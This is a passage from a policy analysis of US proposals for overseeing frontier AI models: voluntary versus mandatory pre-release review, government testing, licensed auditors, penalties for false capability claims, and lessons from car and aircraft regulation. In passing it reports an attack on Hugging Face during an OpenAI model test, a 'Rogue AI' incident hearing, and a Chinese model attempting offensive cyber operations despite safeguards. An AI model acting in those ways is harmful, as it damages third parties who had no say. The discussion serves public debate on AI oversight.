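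That last clause protects Anthropic from a repeat of what happened in June. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that government action took two leading models offline worldwide for 18 days. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives the figure as 19 days and writes that the models were Anthropic's and that an export-control order took them offline.

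On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a broader law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it would include risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent tests, and government power to block models it considered unsafe. Assessing models before internal use would cover a gap left by reviews tied to release. Amodei still opposed a ban. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

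The White House has refused to make its own review mandatory. Executive Order 14409 says that its section on advanced models authorises no compulsory licensing, and the Associated Press reports that in September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". His administration hasn't explained how it will monitor whether they follow the accord they signed. It has still intervened when it chose to, as it did with Anthropic in June, which suggests a preference for acting case by case rather than a refusal to interfere.

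Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a way to put pressure on developers without a new statute. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended making federal contracts conditional on passing a review before release, and using the Defense Production Act to require reports about cyber and weapons risks. The Biden administration relied on the same Act. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports that the group also wanted Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department. The threat of losing contracts might not be enough by itself. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* puts the Pentagon's 2025 spending to bring in commercial AI at nearly $200 million, and the largest developers could afford to lose their share.

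Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* notes that none of these mandatory proposals had become federal law by late November. The House had referred the American AI Security Act to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. An earlier Senate bill, from December 2024, lapsed this way. It would have created a federal AI safety review office and prohibited companies from deploying risky models, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct.

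Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that usually end a filibuster, the Senate practice of blocking a vote by prolonging debate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably within reach but that an override would be hard without weakening the proposed rules. He considers incident reporting and whistleblower protection more likely to attract majorities that large, and suggests attaching measures to bills that Congress has to pass.

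States may again act first. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that California set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that under the recommendations the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. California's existing laws include no such duties or powers.

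### Five ways to check a claim

The table compares five options by what they would add to a developer's claim about a model's hacking ability. The options can be combined, and the American AI Security Act combines three of them by having officials read the developer's information, test the model and decide whether the developer can release it.

| Option | Errors it catches | Delay | Expertise needed | Security risk | Independence |
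|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification only | None in the claim itself | Almost none | Little | Low | The company supplies everything |
| Review of the developer's evidence | Unsupported conclusions, visible gaps in testing | Days or weeks | People who can interpret tests | Moderate, from copies of sensitive reports | Outside judgement, but the company chose the tests |
| Government testing | Abilities the developer missed | Weeks or months | Very high, within government | High, from models with few safeguards | Independent of the company, exposed to politics |
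| Licensed auditors | Broken procedures, and missed abilities if they run tests | Weeks or months, partly during development | High, shared among private bodies | High, because more people hold secrets | Depends on who chooses, pays and licenses them |
| Approval before release | None without one of the other checks | The whole review, plus time for changes | Legal as well as technical | That of the checks it relies on | Independent of the company, most exposed to politics |

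The cheaper options work fairly well when a developer claims "reached", because a single working attack can support that claim. Testing is worth the extra cost mainly when the developer claims "not reached".

American carmakers can sell a new model without the regulator's approval, which is an argument against assuming that every dangerous product needs it. The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, which government researchers crash into walls, but carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests some vehicles, investigates defects and can order recalls.

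This works best for what the standards can measure. It failed badly with General Motors, some of whose cars had an ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. Some employees knew of problems with the switch for about ten years before the 2014 recall, but the company didn't meet its duty to report defects. The regulator had received complaints but missed the warning signs and decided in 2007 not to investigate. GM's compensation fund eventually linked the switch to 124 deaths.

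AI companies can withdraw a model they run on their own computers much faster than a carmaker can repair millions of cars. That makes checks after release more useful for such models than for cars. Withdrawing a model doesn't help if someone has already used it to steal data, or if the company has published its weights. Self-certification requires a standard written by someone other than the manufacturer, and AI has no federal standard for dangerous hacking ability.

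Aviation shows what can go wrong with the stricter options. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the inspection on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the agency could not easily hire enough people to replace them. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software pushed their noses down. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about that software.

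FAA approval was mandatory, but the officials who gave it lacked important facts. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees could inspect on its behalf, and prohibited managers from interfering with those employees' work. Licensed auditors and embedded evaluators in AI would need similar protection. An agency that relied on them would also need enough staff to recheck some of their findings.

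### Penalties for false claims

Governments can also punish false claims after the fact. This doesn't delay releases, because it requires no prior review, and it can apply to statements about capabilities, safeguards or incidents. California's SB 53 already includes a ban on false claims.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The existence of an inquiry doesn't establish whether any company's threshold claim is true or false. But investigators can demand internal documents that the public never sees, and these could show whether a company told customers that a model was below a threshold when its own tests suggested otherwise.

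The FTC's usual remedies are weak for a first offence because it can generally obtain an order against a deceptive practice, but can seek fines only if the company later breaks that order. Congress could strengthen the FTC's role by giving it a clear reporting standard to enforce. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* reports that ten House members asked their leaders to advance several bills, including one that would have the FTC set mandatory public reporting standards for AI models. Those standards would cover training data and algorithms, but would also need to cover test methods to help with threshold claims.

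Lying to a federal agency about a material fact is a crime. A company that invents a test result for the NSA's review therefore risks prosecution, even though the review is voluntary. This gives government reviewers an advantage over private evaluators, because lying to a private evaluator may only be a breach of contract.

Punishment works poorly against honest mistakes, and a developer that did little testing may sincerely believe that its model is harmless. Punishment may also come late. In January 2021, nearly two years after the second 737 MAX crash, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over its deception of the FAA. Punishment also does little about claims as vague as "cannot rule out".

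Hawley prefers liability for the harm itself. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he argued that AI developers should pay for the damage their products cause, as other manufacturers do (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). This would give companies a reason to find dangers even when no rule requires a test. However, victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and a disaster could cost more than the company can pay.

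### The case for mandatory review

Advocates of mandatory rules argue that companies have too much to gain from releasing a model to be its only judges. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Congress to require independent audits and let the government set binding standards. They accepted that the companies' voluntary openness was progress, but objected that the companies decided how far it went.

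Recent conduct gives this argument mixed support. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and spent weeks strengthening its safeguards, although no law required the announcement. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, though no cyber threshold obliged it to. The best answer to these examples comes from Rep. Josh Gottheimer, who praised developers' cooperation over Mythos but said the country could not trust that this would always be the norm, according to his office. A rule matters most for developers that would not behave well without it, and for careful developers whose competitors are catching up.

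Third parties have the strongest claim to protection because a hospital can't opt out of being attacked with a model, whereas customers can read a system card and decide whether to use it. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites the attack on Hugging Face, which had no say in OpenAI's test. The group asks Congress to investigate and to consider independent oversight of how companies develop and test models. Because the attack happened before any release, it supports oversight of testing and internal use more directly than it supports a review before release.

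Americans for Responsible Innovation also complains in its letter that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". That is an exaggeration for models such as Astra, on which UK AISI and Irregular have published results. It is much closer to the truth for models whose developers say they are below a threshold. Few outsiders have reason to spend months testing a model that its developer describes as unremarkable, and the developer has little reason to pay them. Compulsory testing is the most reliable way to get some of these claims checked, and officials could choose some of the models at random so that developers couldn't predict which would be tested most thoroughly.

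### Objections and replies

A review can delay defenders as well as attackers. Banks and software companies want powerful models so that they can find their own flaws before attackers do, and those flaws remain while they wait. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) also argues that a 30-day pause gives China time to steal technology or catch up. The best reply is to let selected defenders use the model during the review, as Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview before any general release. Whether the bill allows this depends on what counts as an initial release. If supplying a model to a few hospitals starts the same review as selling it to everyone, the objection about delaying defenders is strong.

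Critics can also point to the government's shortage of people who know how to test AI. CAISI's small budget and lack of a permanent director are good evidence of this. The NSA has far more experience of hacking, but breaking into systems is a different skill from bringing out everything a model can do. Cantwell would use specialists the government already has. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she calls for the national laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security to take the lead. Britain has shown that a government can build a capable team within a few years. Until the United States has done so, the right to deploy after a missed deadline would limit how long developers have to wait, but it would also let some models out unchecked.

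Political misuse is a more serious danger because extra money would not fix it. A president could delay a critic's model or hurry a donor's through, and secrecy would make either hard to prove. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) reports that five Democratic senators complained in August of opaque standards and unpredictable oversight of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. De Mooy accepts that it is reasonable to review powerful models before release, but wants published thresholds, fixed timelines and clear outcomes. She points out that export controls have long used public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

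The government already intervenes without a law, so refusing to pass one would not remove this danger. A statute could reduce it by stating the grounds for blocking a model and requiring written reasons. Anthropic's proposal to involve a judge would give the strongest protection, but it would be slow in an emergency unless the court could issue a temporary order within hours. Judges would also have to weigh classified evidence about a technology few of them know.

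Sharing a model with the government creates another place it could be stolen from. The risk is greatest under a law like the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let officials demand the weights. Officials don't need the weights for most tests. They could examine the model on the developer's computers, through a connection that shows its answers and reasoning but not the weights. The developer could then watch how officials test, so the NSA would have to either reveal some of its methods or bring its own sealed equipment. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China can already steal weights from American companies. If so, better security at the companies would do more good than withholding models from the government.

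Mandatory review might also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities. A company whose staff spend months trying to make a model hack may produce the evidence that delays its release, while a competitor that looks less hard has no such evidence to disclose. Penalties for hiding known risks, which *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* recommends, could make this worse because they would not apply to developers that never found the risks. To counter this, regulators could require review regardless of what the developer finds. Regulations could cover models by size or by their results on a short government test, and require a minimum amount of elicitation from every developer. Officials could also review a developer's models faster if its earlier claims had held up under testing.

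The hardest objection to answer concerns foreign and open-weight models, because an American law can't make a Chinese company submit a model before publishing it. In a letter to the Commerce Department about its testing centre, Khanna (2026) cites a joint British and American test of the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Gottheimer's second bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. That might keep federal offices from using an unsafe model, but it would not stop criminals from using the same model to attack them.

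Reviewing American models can still be worthwhile if they are the most capable, because it gives defenders time before weaker copies spread. The leading Chinese model was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits in November, but the argument weakens as that gap closes. Strict rules could also push customers towards foreign models if the review greatly delayed American ones. Officials can quickly test foreign open-weight models once they are published and warn those at risk, which needs the same staff and practice networks as a review before release.
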